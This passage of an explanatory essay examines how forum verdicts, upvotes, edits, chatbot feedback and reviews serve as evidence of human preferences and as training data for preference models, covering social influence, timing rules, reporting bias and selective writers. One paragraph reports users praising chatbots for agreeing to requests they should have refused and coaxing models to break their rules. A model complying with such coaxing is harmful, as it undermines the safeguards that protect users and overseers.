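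Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, measured how much difference this might make. They took 135 dilemmas from the forum, with 54,827 verdicts, and gave two to each of 2,159 participants, whom they randomly assigned to four groups. Participants judged a dilemma and rated their confidence. One group then saw what share of the forum's commenters agreed with them, another saw how certain the commenters on each side had sounded, and a third saw both. The fourth saw neither and chose a topic for the dilemma instead. Everyone then judged the dilemma again.

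| What participants saw | Judgements that weakened | Judgements that strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side sounded | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How the verdicts divided | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

The 15.9 per cent figure for weakened judgements covers both participants who changed their verdict and those who only became less confident in it. The figures for strengthened judgements leave out participants who were already as confident as the scale allowed.

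Participants learned how the commenters' verdicts divided but were given no arguments or new facts. Their judgements weakened in 27.3 per cent of cases when most commenters disagreed with them, but in only 7.9 per cent when most agreed. One participant explained that a split of almost 50/50 "leaves me a little uncertain either way".

The pressure on the forum could be stronger or weaker than this. Chen and colleagues chose mostly divided dilemmas, so participants in the minority usually had plenty of company, which a lone dissenter on the forum lacks. Participants had also committed to an answer before they saw anyone else's, whereas someone on the forum can read twenty comments before forming a view. On the other hand, people who find themselves outnumbered on the forum may not comment, and the count of verdicts would then overstate the community's agreement.

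Early comments have the most opportunity to influence later ones. According to *amitheasshole flairs*, a web page with data from the forum's bot for late 2022 and early 2023, posts received an average of 140 comments, and the comment that ended up on top appeared an average of 14.5 minutes after the post. Reddit lets moderators hide the scores of new comments for a time and show comments in random order. Either measure would make it harder to see which verdict is ahead, but readers could still see the labels in the comments.

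Even a little influence greatly reduces how much a large number of comments can tell us. If the verdicts of any two commenters on a post have a correlation of ρ because of what both have read there, n comments measure the community's opinion only as precisely as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With an invented but modest ρ of 0.05, 100 comments are equivalent to about 17 independent ones. The formula covers only precision. If the first few comments happened to lead everyone else to blame the poster, another thousand would not correct the error.

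Influence from other commenters can also make verdicts better informed. For example, a commenter may point out that the father has a second daughter living next door, and readers may change their minds because of it. Researchers studying a thread can therefore benefit from separating verdicts that come with a new reason from those that only repeat the leading verdict.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count comments or upvotes. Chen and colleagues counted comments because they think upvotes tend to go to the side that is already winning. Yudkin and colleagues weighted each comment by its upvotes, since most readers vote without commenting, and found that the weighted and unweighted results correlated at 0.96. Both could be right, because if upvotes turned every 60-40 split into an 80-20 split, the two measures would still rank the posts in much the same order. Upvotes may therefore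 be good enough for identifying the posts people condemn most, but a count of comments is safer for measuring how divided people are.

### Taking the side of someone similar

Commenters may also judge a poster more kindly if the two have something in common. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, examined 126,716 comments on 36,163 posts from 2018 to 2022. Posters on the forum often give their age and gender, so the researchers could find these details for commenters who had also posted their own stories.

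About 70 per cent of the comments sided with the poster. After adjusting for the topic and length of the post, among other things, Hou and colleagues found that commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to side with a poster of their own gender. Closeness in age had a smaller effect. For example, 20-year-old commenters were about one percentage point more likely to side with a 20-year-old poster than with a 30-year-old one.

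When the poster was in conflict with someone of a different gender, sharing the poster's gender made a commenter 5.43 points more likely to take the poster's side. It made no detectable difference when the two people in conflict were of the same gender. On these figures, women on the forum would be no more inclined than men to favour the woman who turned down the job, because her quarrel is with her sister.

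Hou and colleagues cite an earlier study by Betti and colleagues, who concluded that the forum's judgements are not biased by gender. Both findings can hold if men and women each favour their own gender, because the two preferences partly cancel out. They would cancel completely only if men and women commented equally often, but women wrote 81 per cent of the comments in Hou and colleagues' data. With those proportions, a preference of 3.18 points would give female posters an advantage of about two points, unless something else favoured men. An advantage of that size is easy to miss in a single study and hardly matters for a single post.

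The data are observational, so they can't show why commenters lean this way. Loyalty is one possibility. Another is that women who read about a woman's argument with her husband recognise details that men overlook, in which case men and women differ partly in how they read the facts.

### Outrage and applause

Research on Twitter by the psychologist William Brady and his colleagues suggests that the commenters who sound angriest are not necessarily the ones who care most. They found that people who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage went on to express more of it. In a separate study, they asked people who had just posted about politics how outraged they were. Other people who read the posts thought the writers were more outraged than the writers said they were.

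A program that measured how much people mind something by how furious their language is could therefore overestimate it for two reasons: approval encourages stronger language, and readers take strong language as a sign of stronger feelings. Nobody seems to have shown that this happens on r/AmItheAsshole, where people write more about flatmates and in-laws than about politics. But it may happen there too, because comments earn upvotes and withering remarks are more entertaining than balanced ones.

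Sounding confident also affects other people's verdicts. When Chen and colleagues told participants only how certain each side had sounded, participants' judgements weakened in 18.5 per cent of cases if their opponents had sounded more certain, and in 5.3 per cent otherwise. An angry comment that calls someone a monster probably sounds certain too, although anger and certainty are different.

### What norms are good for

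Even if verdicts show norms more than preferences, norms are arguably still worth learning. Lourie and colleagues argue that machines need to anticipate how the people around them will judge things, whichever norms their makers build in. Most people dislike being condemned, and the posters on this forum care enough to ask how others judge them. For example, someone who wants help writing to her sister would probably like to know if most people would find one of her sentences unforgivable.

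Norms also carry information about people who aren't present. A man may strongly and sincerely prefer to park across his neighbour's drive. A system that learned only from his choices would help him do it, whereas one that had learned from a few thousand verdicts would predict that other people mind, even without data on that neighbour. This seems the best use for verdicts in learning what people want. They show roughly which preferences tend to conflict and whose wishes bystanders think should give way.

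Bystanders can be nearly unanimous and still be badly wrong about what the people they judge want or need. For much of the twentieth century, most people in many countries would have condemned two men for living together as a couple. A machine trained on those verdicts would have learned the norm accurately and helped to keep such couples apart.

Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate in another. Many r/AmItheAsshole users think an adult may take a job wherever she likes. But in a family where unmarried daughters have always stayed with their parents, the woman's refusal would need no explanation, and her relatives would have been harshest on the sister who told her to go.

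## Votes, edits and replies as choices between texts

Readers of the woman's post have to guess what else she could have done. They have less to guess when the options are texts and a website has kept both. For example, forum readers may vote one answer to a question above another. An editor may replace a sentence in an encyclopedia, with the old version kept in the page's history. A user may complain about a chatbot's reply.

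People who vote, edit or reply express a preference for one text over another. Someone who upvotes a lentil soup recipe may never cook it. She may like how clearly it is written, or agree with a remark about salt. Her vote is good evidence of what she likes to read when somebody has asked for a soup recipe, but weak evidence that she wants soup.

The preference is also collective. Forum users vote on each answer separately, so a hundred people may upvote one answer and sixty different people may upvote another, even if no reader compared the two.

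### Why the later answer has to win

Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues turned such votes into the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which has 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums. They chose large forums where people ask for help with subjects such as baking, engineering and law, and avoided those where answers are mostly personal experience. A comment's score is 1 plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Both comments in a pair must have a score of at least 2, and the higher-scoring one must not have been posted before the other.

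The last condition may seem odd, but invented vote counts show why it is needed. Suppose 1,000 people read a question between nine and noon, and another 200 read it in the afternoon:

| Answer | Posted | Readers | Upvotes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 a.m. | 1,200 | 60 | 61 |
| Second | Noon | 200 | 40 | 41 |

One reader in 20 upvoted the first answer, and one in five upvoted the second. Comparing only the scores would wrongly favor the first answer, so SHP leaves this pair out. If the second answer had received 70 upvotes, it would have outscored the first with a sixth as many readers, and SHP would count it as preferred.

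The minimum score matters too, because when scores are negative, the answer with the higher score may be the one its readers disliked more. Suppose the first answer had 12 more downvotes than upvotes and the second had 10 more. The second would have the higher score, −9 against −11, even though a net 5 per cent of its readers downvoted it, compared with 1 per cent for the first.

The timing rule loses a lot of useful data, because it also discards every pair in which the earlier answer scored higher because it was better. It also assumes that the earlier answer had at least as many readers as the later one. This may be false, because Reddit often shows high-scoring comments first, so a later answer with a higher score may attract readers who never scroll down to the earlier one.

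SHP's timing rule is also easy to lose track of. SHP's own documentation reverses it in one place. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), which tests a method for adjusting language models on 1,000 SHP pairs, describes the preferred comment only as the higher-rated one, while *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives the rule correctly. These differences don't change the SHP pairs, but someone who built a new dataset from the shorter description would fill it with answers that were preferred mainly because they were posted early.

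If someone posts a correct answer two days late, when everybody has stopped reading, its score stays at 1. Without the timing rule, a dataset could record that people preferred every earlier answer to it, although nobody rejected it, just as the woman didn't reject working from home if the idea never occurred to her. SHP records nothing about this answer, which seems right, but a program trained on SHP won't learn that it was a good answer.

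### One early vote

The timing rule corrects for how many people saw an answer, but not for the effect of seeing its score. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) measured that effect on a news site, which the researchers can't name but MIT News compares to Reddit. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers randomly added a single upvote or downvote to comments, then watched how other people voted (Aral, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2014).

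A false upvote made positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised the final score by 25 per cent on average. A false downvote had no such lasting effect, because other users tended to correct it.

Suppose two equally good answers would each score 40. If the later one gets a stray upvote early on and gains the average 25 per cent, it will finish at 50, and SHP will count it as preferred. SHP's makers acknowledge that their labels might differ if people had voted without seeing the scores. They suggest training only on pairs with a large gap, such as one score at least twice the other. That should help, since the average effect is far too small to double a score.

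What the extra votes show about preferences depends on why people cast them. *Social influence bias* attributes the effect to both changed opinions and more people voting, on a site where users already tended to upvote. If an early upvote only draws more voters to a comment, the higher score doesn't measure how much each of them liked it. If the upvote changes their opinions, they do prefer the comment, but they might have preferred a rival comment if it had received the early upvote instead.

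### Training on forum votes

AI companies have used votes like these to train preference models, which are programs that give higher scores to texts people are more likely to prefer. The companies usually compare two texts using the noisy-rational model, with b set to 1 and the program's scores in place of utilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made highly probable under this model.

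Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted such a program to learn from a small number of expensive human judgements. They therefore put an extra stage of training before those judgements, using three public sources:

- 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.
- 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, in which the one with more upvotes counted as better.
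- 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages, before and after an editor undid suspected vandalism.

"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" scored each Stack Exchange answer by adding one to its upvotes, taking the base-2 logarithm and rounding the result. An answer got an extra point if the person who asked the question had accepted it. An unaccepted answer with seven upvotes therefore scores 3, as does an accepted answer with three upvotes. The paper describes no rule to account for when answers were posted, so an early answer could outscore a later one simply because more people saw it.

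In the Wikipedia pairs, the vandal preferred his own version and the editor who removed it preferred the old one. The dataset keeps only the editor's preference. This is reasonable for an encyclopedia, and most readers would agree with the editor, but it is a judgement about whose preference should count.

The extra stage helped most when human judgements were scarce. With only 500 pairs of judgements, it improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but not for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the benefit was smaller. The tests included choosing between summaries and judging whether actions were moral, tasks that have little to do with Stack Exchange.

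Two details suggest that the models were learning other things besides what people like. First, labelling texts "good" or "bad" worked better than ranking them, by about 5 points of accuracy with 500 pairs of human judgements and 2 points with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model has to unlearn a forum's detailed ranking before it can learn a different one. Second, training on the preferences often did more harm than good unless the model was also trained to predict the better text. The researchers suggest that without this extra training the model picked up trivial features such as length.

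Their models are obsolete, but the data are still in use. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a successor to SHP, combines Reddit with Stack Exchange. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses both sources as collections of ranked human answers and keeps the unpopular answers. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence* measures success on SHP with a preference model trained on SHP, so a high score there means only that the model predicts Reddit users would approve.

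The most ambitious recent attempt is by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, from Alibaba and Fudan University. They first trained a model on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources and tested whether it could pick the better of two chatbot replies. Guessing would be right about half the time:

| Source of the votes | Replies that users preferred | Replies that were correct |
|---|---|---|
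| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% |

Surprisingly, votes on mathematics answers predict other preferences as well as votes on all subjects do. SHP's makers had warned that a model trained on cooking questions would do badly on questions about cars. Perhaps a general liking for complete and relevant answers carries over between subjects. But 62.9 per cent accuracy is not much better than chance, so much evidently doesn't carry over.

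Wang and colleagues then trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting answers that contained planted errors or missed the point. The larger ones also improved on many questions with a right answer. Results on tests of taste showed no such trend. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of those tests reward a style, such as length, that had come to have less effect on their models' ratings. Stack Exchange votes therefore seem to contain more information about what makes an answer correct than about what people enjoy.

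### A witty wrong answer

Someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. A joke reply gets 400 upvotes, while a reply with sound advice gets 35.

More voters rewarded the joke, but most of them had no rice to worry about. The person who asked did, and accepting the second answer would be the best evidence of what he wanted. Askell and colleagues' scoring would give that little weight. The joke gets 9 points, while the advice gets 5 for its votes and 1 for being accepted. A program trained on this pair would learn to favor the joke over the advice, even when the person asking might be about to eat something unsafe.

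SHP's makers warn that the preferred answer isn't always the more factual one, though forums such as r/AskHistorians expect evidence and have strict moderators. In WorldPM, models trained on more Stack Exchange votes got better at finding errors, which suggests that jokes don't usually beat correct answers there. On a forum for jokes, the same 400 votes would be the right evidence. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) sensibly treats upvotes on jokes and votes on mathematics answers as separate tasks.

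### Complaints to a chatbot

A complaint has one great advantage over a vote: it usually comes from the person who wanted something, and often includes what was wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such remarks in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with language models. They read 223 conversations and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them:

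| What the user did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for clarification | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and how to fix it | 18 |
| Pointed out an error only | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the model | 9 |

They then had a language model search the whole collection, which produced 173,859 examples, about 15 negative ones for each positive. Many of these were wrong. In the conversations the researchers had read themselves, the model marked 134 passages as feedback, 58 of them correctly, and missed 43 others that it should have marked.

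Even so, training on the positive examples seemed to help. A person who compared 100 pairs of replies preferred the largest trained model's replies to the untrained version's 77 per cent of the time. But the untrained version had never learned to hold a conversation. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained the same model on randomly chosen chats, GPT-4 preferred its replies to the untrained version's 75 per cent of the time. The figure for the model trained on praised replies was 78 per cent, so most of the gain came from training on conversations at all, and selecting the replies users had liked added little.

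Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, were more sceptical. They labelled every user message after the first for feedback in 109 conversations from LMSYS and WildChat, where people used a free chatbot for everyday tasks. In long conversations, 109 of the 111 user messages from the fifth onward contained feedback.

Praise was a poor guide to good behaviour. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, because users praised models for agreeing to things the models should have refused. Some users were deliberately encouraging a model to break its rules. Their thanks are good evidence of what they wanted, but not of what anyone else would want the model to do.

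Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to requests that had led to one, either from the request alone or after reading the first reply and the complaint as well. They trained two smaller models on each set and had GPT-4 grade the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on a sample from WildBench, which has longer and harder requests. These are the scores for training on WildChat:

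| Test | Model | Request alone | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench | Vicuna | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildBench | Mistral | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaints improved answers to short questions but worsened answers to harder requests. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because WildBench requests already specify what the user wants, and a model trained to infer unstated wishes follows instructions less closely.

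Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, respond that the graders are at fault. They asked two models to improve replies that users had complained about. The larger model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases when shown the complaint and 70 per cent when not. The smaller model fixed it in 53 per cent and 26 per cent. Yet when only the version written with the complaint had fixed the problem, another language model preferred that version just 34 per cent of the time for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller.

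This criticism of automatic graders is fair, but the result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that has read a complaint is bound to address it more often than one that hasn't. Human checkers also agreed only weakly with the automatic test of whether a real user's problem had been fixed (0.24, where 0 is chance).

The disagreement is partly about whose preferences the complaints reveal. In the 2026 study's example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The complaint is excellent evidence of what that user wants, but it isn't a reason to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model decide which complaints should change the answer for everyone who asked the same question, and it selected only 47.9 per cent of them. A program that learned from all the complaints would often apply one person's wishes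 to somebody else.

### Users who leave without complaint

A user who asks a chatbot one question and then closes the window may have got what she needed, or she may have given up. The 2024 study excluded such conversations because they contain no feedback. Removing the shortest conversations left only 334,319 of the million, so most users' opinions of what they read are missing from the data. The users who did comment may not be typical of the rest.

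Users who don't complain about a reply may still be dissatisfied with it. In 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, Don-Yehiya and colleagues report 48 errors by the chatbot but only 11 cases of negative feedback. If each complaint was about a different error, users didn't complain about the other 37. People may complain more now, since they expect more of chatbots and have some hope that the next reply will be better.

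Suppose that 70 per cent of replies satisfy the user, that 95 per cent of satisfied users say nothing, and that 77 per cent of dissatisfied users also say nothing, which is roughly the rate in those old conversations. The probability that a silent user is satisfied is then (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.77), or about 74 per cent, only four points higher than before. If nine in ten dissatisfied users complained, it would be about 96 per cent. A company would therefore have to know how often its dissatisfied users complain before it could learn much from the silent ones.

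## Who writes, and what gets written down

Users who leave a chatbot without a word are missing from one company's records, but far more people are missing from the written record. Answering a question after his TED talk, Russell said a machine would have to understand that books are "very biased in the evidence they contain", because they are only about kings, princes and elite white men. He was exaggerating, since many novels are about other people, such as governesses, but people with power and schooling left far more writing than anybody else.

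An experience can become evidence in a corpus only if somebody thinks it worth telling, that person is someone who writes such things down, and the text survives until a researcher collects it.

The woman's refusal of the job passed all three. A colleague who turned down a similar offer without hesitating may have thought it wasn't worth writing about. Another may have agonised for weeks but talked about it only with his wife.

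### Thirty-eight posts

Suppose 1,000 people move to another city for work. Of these, 900 are satisfied with the move, and 2 per cent of them write a post about it online. The other 100 are dissatisfied, and 20 per cent of them write one. That makes 18 posts by satisfied people and 20 by dissatisfied people, so dissatisfied people write 53 per cent of the posts, although they are only 10 per cent of those who moved.

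Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, gives the general formula:

share of posts = share of people × p / p̄

Here p is the probability that a member of the group writes, and p̄ is the average of p over everyone. In the example, p̄ is 3.8 per cent. Dissatisfied people are 5.3 times as likely to write as the average person, so they make up 10 per cent of the population but 53 per cent of the writers.

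A researcher who knew the writing rates could correct for this by dividing each count by its rate. The 18 satisfied posts stand for 18 / 0.02 = 900 people and the 20 dissatisfied ones for 20 / 0.20 = 100, which gives the true dissatisfied share of 10 per cent. But if she guesses that only 10 per cent of dissatisfied people write, her 20 complaints stand for 200 people, and she concludes that 200 of 1,100, or about 18 per cent, are dissatisfied.

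If she halved both rates, her estimates would be 1,800 and 200, which is still 10 per cent. So she only needs to know how many times likelier the dissatisfied are to write. She can't work this out from the posts, even with a million more in the same split.

### Events that seem worth telling

The same person will write about some events and not others. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They looked up phrases in a record of about a trillion words of web text from around 2006:

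| Word or phrase | Times it appeared |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

Nobody would conclude from this that murder is more common than hugging, but a program that only counted words might.

Their figures on accidents show how large the gap can be. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006. The web text mentioned motorcycle crashes 269,158 times and plane crashes 603,933 times. That is fewer than three mentions for every motorcycle crash and more than 7,000 for every plane crash. The comparison is rough, because people also write about crashes from other years and countries, but adjusting for that is unlikely to close the gap.

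Like Riedl, Gordon and Van Durme say that people leave out what their listeners already know. They add that people report what they value, even when it is unsurprising, and leave out unusual things that don't matter, such as a scratch on somebody's arm. An account of a forest fire will include the houses it destroyed and usually leave out the chipmunks.

Counting how often a topic appears in text is a poor way to measure how much people care about it. Almost everyone wants to keep breathing more than they want to win a race, but breathing is so easy that few people ever say they want to. Frequency is a better guide to what people care about and can't take for granted.

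Shwartz and Choi found in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* that language models were better than raw counts at judging how plausible common but unmentioned things are. But the models also tended to overestimate very rare things, which made the existing bias worse.

Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for what writers take for granted. Someone who writes that he dropped a glass but it didn't break shows that he expected it to break. Preferences can be inferred the same way. "He took the job even though it meant leaving his father" suggests that leaving one's father normally counts against a job. The "but" after the salary in the woman's post is another example. A program could collect thousands of such sentences. They would be useful evidence of what writers expect other people to want, though that is not quite the same as what other people want.

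### More good news or more bad?

Some evidence suggests that text is too gloomy and some that it is too cheerful, so a researcher can't correct for the bias by always adjusting in the same direction.

In 2015, Peter Dodds and colleagues reported that people rate the most common words in ten languages as pleasant more often than unpleasant. The words came from sources such as books, news and song lyrics. In 2023, Claire Robertson and colleagues reported on experiments in which the website Upworthy had shown randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same story. Negative words in a headline made readers more likely to click, and positive words made them less likely.

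These findings are compatible because one is about the words people use and the other is about what they click on. A complaint can also contain pleasant words. When the sister says the woman is throwing her life away, "life" is probably the only word that would score highly for pleasantness. So we can't conclude from a surplus of pleasant words that people mostly write about things they like, or from their clicks on negative headlines that they would like the world to be worse.

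Gordon and Van Durme's counts also favor bad news in one case and good news in another. People wrote "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time", but they wrote "won the race" more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. Being late and winning a race both make better stories than their alternatives. A correction that assumed people mostly report bad news would make the figures for races less accurate.

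### People who write reviews

Reviews are the best place to study who writes, because shops have records of who bought what. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007) report in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?* that 78 per cent of book reviews on Amazon in 2005 gave four or five stars. Most products had many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and few in between, so a graph of the ratings is shaped like a J.

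Perhaps people really do love or hate most things. To find out, Hu and colleagues gave a music CD, *Mr. A-Z*, to 66 students and asked all of them to review it. Sixty did:

| | Amazon reviewers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.54 | 3.12 |
| Five stars | almost half | 3% |
| One star | 17% | 7% |

Most of the students thought that the CD was middling, and hardly anybody loved it.

Hu and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. People buy things they expect to like, so those who would have hated the CD mostly never bought it. Among buyers, people with strong feelings are more likely to write a review. Students who felt more strongly said they would be more willing to post a review on Amazon (a correlation of 0.62).

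Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't show how much each contributes, because the students hadn't chosen the CD or chosen to review it. It also covered one CD and 60 students, so the 3 per cent who gave it five stars were two people.

Reviewers have usually chosen to buy the product, and this selection effect matters most for inferring preferences. A high average rating for a horror novel shows that people who like horror novels liked this one. A program that treated the rating as a measure of what people in general enjoy would often recommend horror to people who dislike it. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, point out that even among buyers, the first may have different preferences from those who buy later, and that readers of the early reviews may not correct for this successfully.

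The J shape also appears on platforms other than Amazon. *The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, 2020) covers more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. Most reviews on most platforms were at the extremes, but how extreme they were depended on how selectively customers chose what to review. That fits the idea that people write mainly when they feel strongly.

### What silent guests thought

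A shop usually can't tell what its silent customers thought, but Karaman had data from a hotel group that could. It asked guests to rate their stay privately, out of 10, and then invited a random quarter of those who answered to write a public review. Some of the others went to the website and wrote one anyway. This made it possible to compare 389,789 private ratings with the decision to write. These are the probabilities implied by Karaman's statistical model:

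| Private rating | Chance of writing without an invitation | Chance of writing after one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Among guests who weren't invited to write, the angriest were more than six times as likely to do so as those who gave a 7. Guests with ratings of 4 or below made up 5 per cent of this group but 10 per cent of those in it who wrote. Among invited guests, the angriest were only 1.6 times as likely to write as those who gave a 7, so the invitations led many guests whose stay had been merely all right to write.

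The invited guests had just finished a survey, and Karaman suggests that people who have agreed to one small request are more willing to agree to another. An invitation sent to strangers would probably have less effect.

Invitations changed the mix of ratings considerably, but reviews overstated the average guest's satisfaction by about the same amount with or without one, so a researcher who checked only the average would have missed the change.

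The private ratings also come from people who chose to answer a survey, only about 2 per cent of the guests who received it, and they cover only members of the hotel group's loyalty scheme. Karaman's study is still useful, but it measures who writes among people who fill in surveys, which leaves out most guests.

Even with a representative set of reviewers, ratings might not mean the same thing from year to year. In *Shifting Standards or Changing Preferences?*, Fang and Sun used language models to compare the experiences described in nearly seven million Yelp reviews with their star ratings. They attribute 65 per cent of the rise in five-star ratings to reviewers giving more stars for the same sort of experience, but 80 per cent of the rise in one-star ratings to worse experiences. The text of a review may therefore be better evidence than its score. Bondi and Rossi observe in *Online Reviews*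 that reviewers' expectations make reviews harder still to interpret. A guest who expected luxury may complain about a room that would delight someone who expected a hostel.

### Whose lives reach the web

People who write about their lives online are not a random sample of humanity. Some people can't read or have no internet connection, and others would never tell strangers about a quarrel with their sister. Those who do write are spread unevenly across forums. Women, for example, wrote most of the r/AmItheAsshole comments that Hou and colleagues studied.

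Many developers of language models have used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. English makes up a far larger share of this archive than of the world's conversations. Hindi and Bengali have hundreds of millions of speakers but make up only a tiny share of its pages. If a language model learned from this archive how adult children feel about leaving their parents, it would learn mostly from people who write in English.

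Who writes the training text seems to affect the models' answers. Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared answers from OpenAI's models with those of people in many countries, and found that the models' answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and culturally similar countries. The web text may not be the only cause, because companies later train their models on other people's judgements too.

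### A survey that agrees with Reddit

Bhatia and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. They worried that r/Advice, the source of most of their dilemmas, might mainly attract unusual people with unusual problems. So they collected another 1,491 dilemmas by asking 497 Americans, whose mix of age, sex and ethnicity matched the country's, to describe three important ones from their own lives. How often each of the 207 attributes came up on the forum correlated at 0.90 with how often it came up in the survey.

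That figure is high, which suggests that people who post on r/Advice face much the same kinds of problem as other Americans. It isn't merely the result of the method scoring all dilemmas alike, since the attributes on a careers forum were only weakly correlated with those on forums about friendship and relationships.

However, part of the agreement may come from the method. GPT-3.5 processed both sets of dilemmas and sometimes added considerations that weren't in the original text, as it did for the married father. If it added the same stock considerations to survey answers and forum posts, the two would look more alike than they are.

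More importantly, similar topics don't imply similar preferences. A fifth of all dilemmas in each of two towns might set family against money, yet 80 per cent of people might choose family in one town and money in the other. The dilemmas could match on every attribute even though most people in the two towns wanted opposite things. The correlation is evidence only about which choices people face, and Bhatia and colleagues use it only for that.

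Sex and romance came up less often in the survey than on r/Advice. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that people may be less comfortable discussing them in a survey, which seems likely. But the survey's participants were 48 years old on average, and younger people may have more dilemmas of this kind. The forum is the better record if embarrassment explains the difference, but if the reason is age, the survey is closer to the country as a whole.

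The survey's sample was also selective. Everyone in it was a member of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 269 people withdrew before finishing. Those who found it hard to describe three important dilemmas may have been the most likely to withdraw.

Anonymity may make forum posts more honest than signed accounts. Bhatia and colleagues argue that people on r/Advice have little reason to flatter themselves, because an inaccurate description would get them worse advice. This argument is persuasive for posters who haven't decided yet, but the woman who turned down the job had already made her choice and may have wanted approval more than advice.

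### Texts that survive

Jane Austen's sister Cassandra burned most of the letters Jane wrote to her. We don't know what was in them, but people usually burn letters to keep something private. Surviving letters may therefore make their writers seem more contented, or at least more discreet, than they were.

A machine can easily treat surviving records as representative of the past. Gordon and Van Durme recount that Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone from that period in its knowledge base was.

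Forums also lose texts, though usually for more ordinary reasons. Moderators remove posts that break the rules, and r/Advice asks people not to post about which car to buy, technical problems or their own looks. Someone who studied only r/Advice might wrongly conclude that Americans have no trouble choosing a car. People also rarely ask forums about everyday choices, such as what to have for breakfast, so these preferences are largely missing even though people act on them far more often than they change jobs.

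Researchers then discard some of what people write. Bhatia and colleagues left out posts of fewer than 500 characters or more than 2,500, because short posts contained too little information and long ones were expensive and hard for the model to process. The woman's post, at around 200 characters, would have been too short. The limits on length, like the restriction to two options, were reasonable, but they favour people who can set out a problem neatly over people in real distress, who may write two lines or ten pages.

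### Text that nobody lived through

A growing share of online text comes from language models, and some of it describes events that never happened, so it isn't evidence of anyone's choices. Other posts are true accounts that the writer asked a chatbot to tidy up. These may still be evidence of a choice, but the chatbot could easily have replaced "I still think about it" with a clear statement of regret that the writer never made.

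Companies were writing fake favourable reviews of themselves long before chatbots existed, and Karaman's hotel group guarded against this by requiring a reservation code. There is no similar check on whether the woman on the forum really turned down a job.

Machine-written posts also distort the correction for writing rates. Suppose a language model adds 20 invented complaints to the 38 posts about moving to another city. A researcher who doesn't notice counts 40 complaints instead of 20. Even if she knows that 20 per cent of dissatisfied people write, she concludes that 40 / 0.20 = 200 people are unhappy, 100 of whom don't exist, and her estimate of the unhappy share rises from 10 per cent to 18 per cent.

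If the invented posts instead had the same proportion of complaints as the real ones, they wouldn't change that proportion but would still make the evidence look stronger than it is. A hundred posts that a program generates from 38 people's accounts of moving still reflect only those 38 people's experience.

The simplest way to avoid AI-generated text is to use older text. Bhatia and colleagues' Reddit data end in December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so very little of what they studied can have come from it. For their survey, which people answered later, they blocked participants from pasting text into the response box. Older text can't show what people have come to want since it was written, and this limitation grows every year.

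### Correcting for the missing writers

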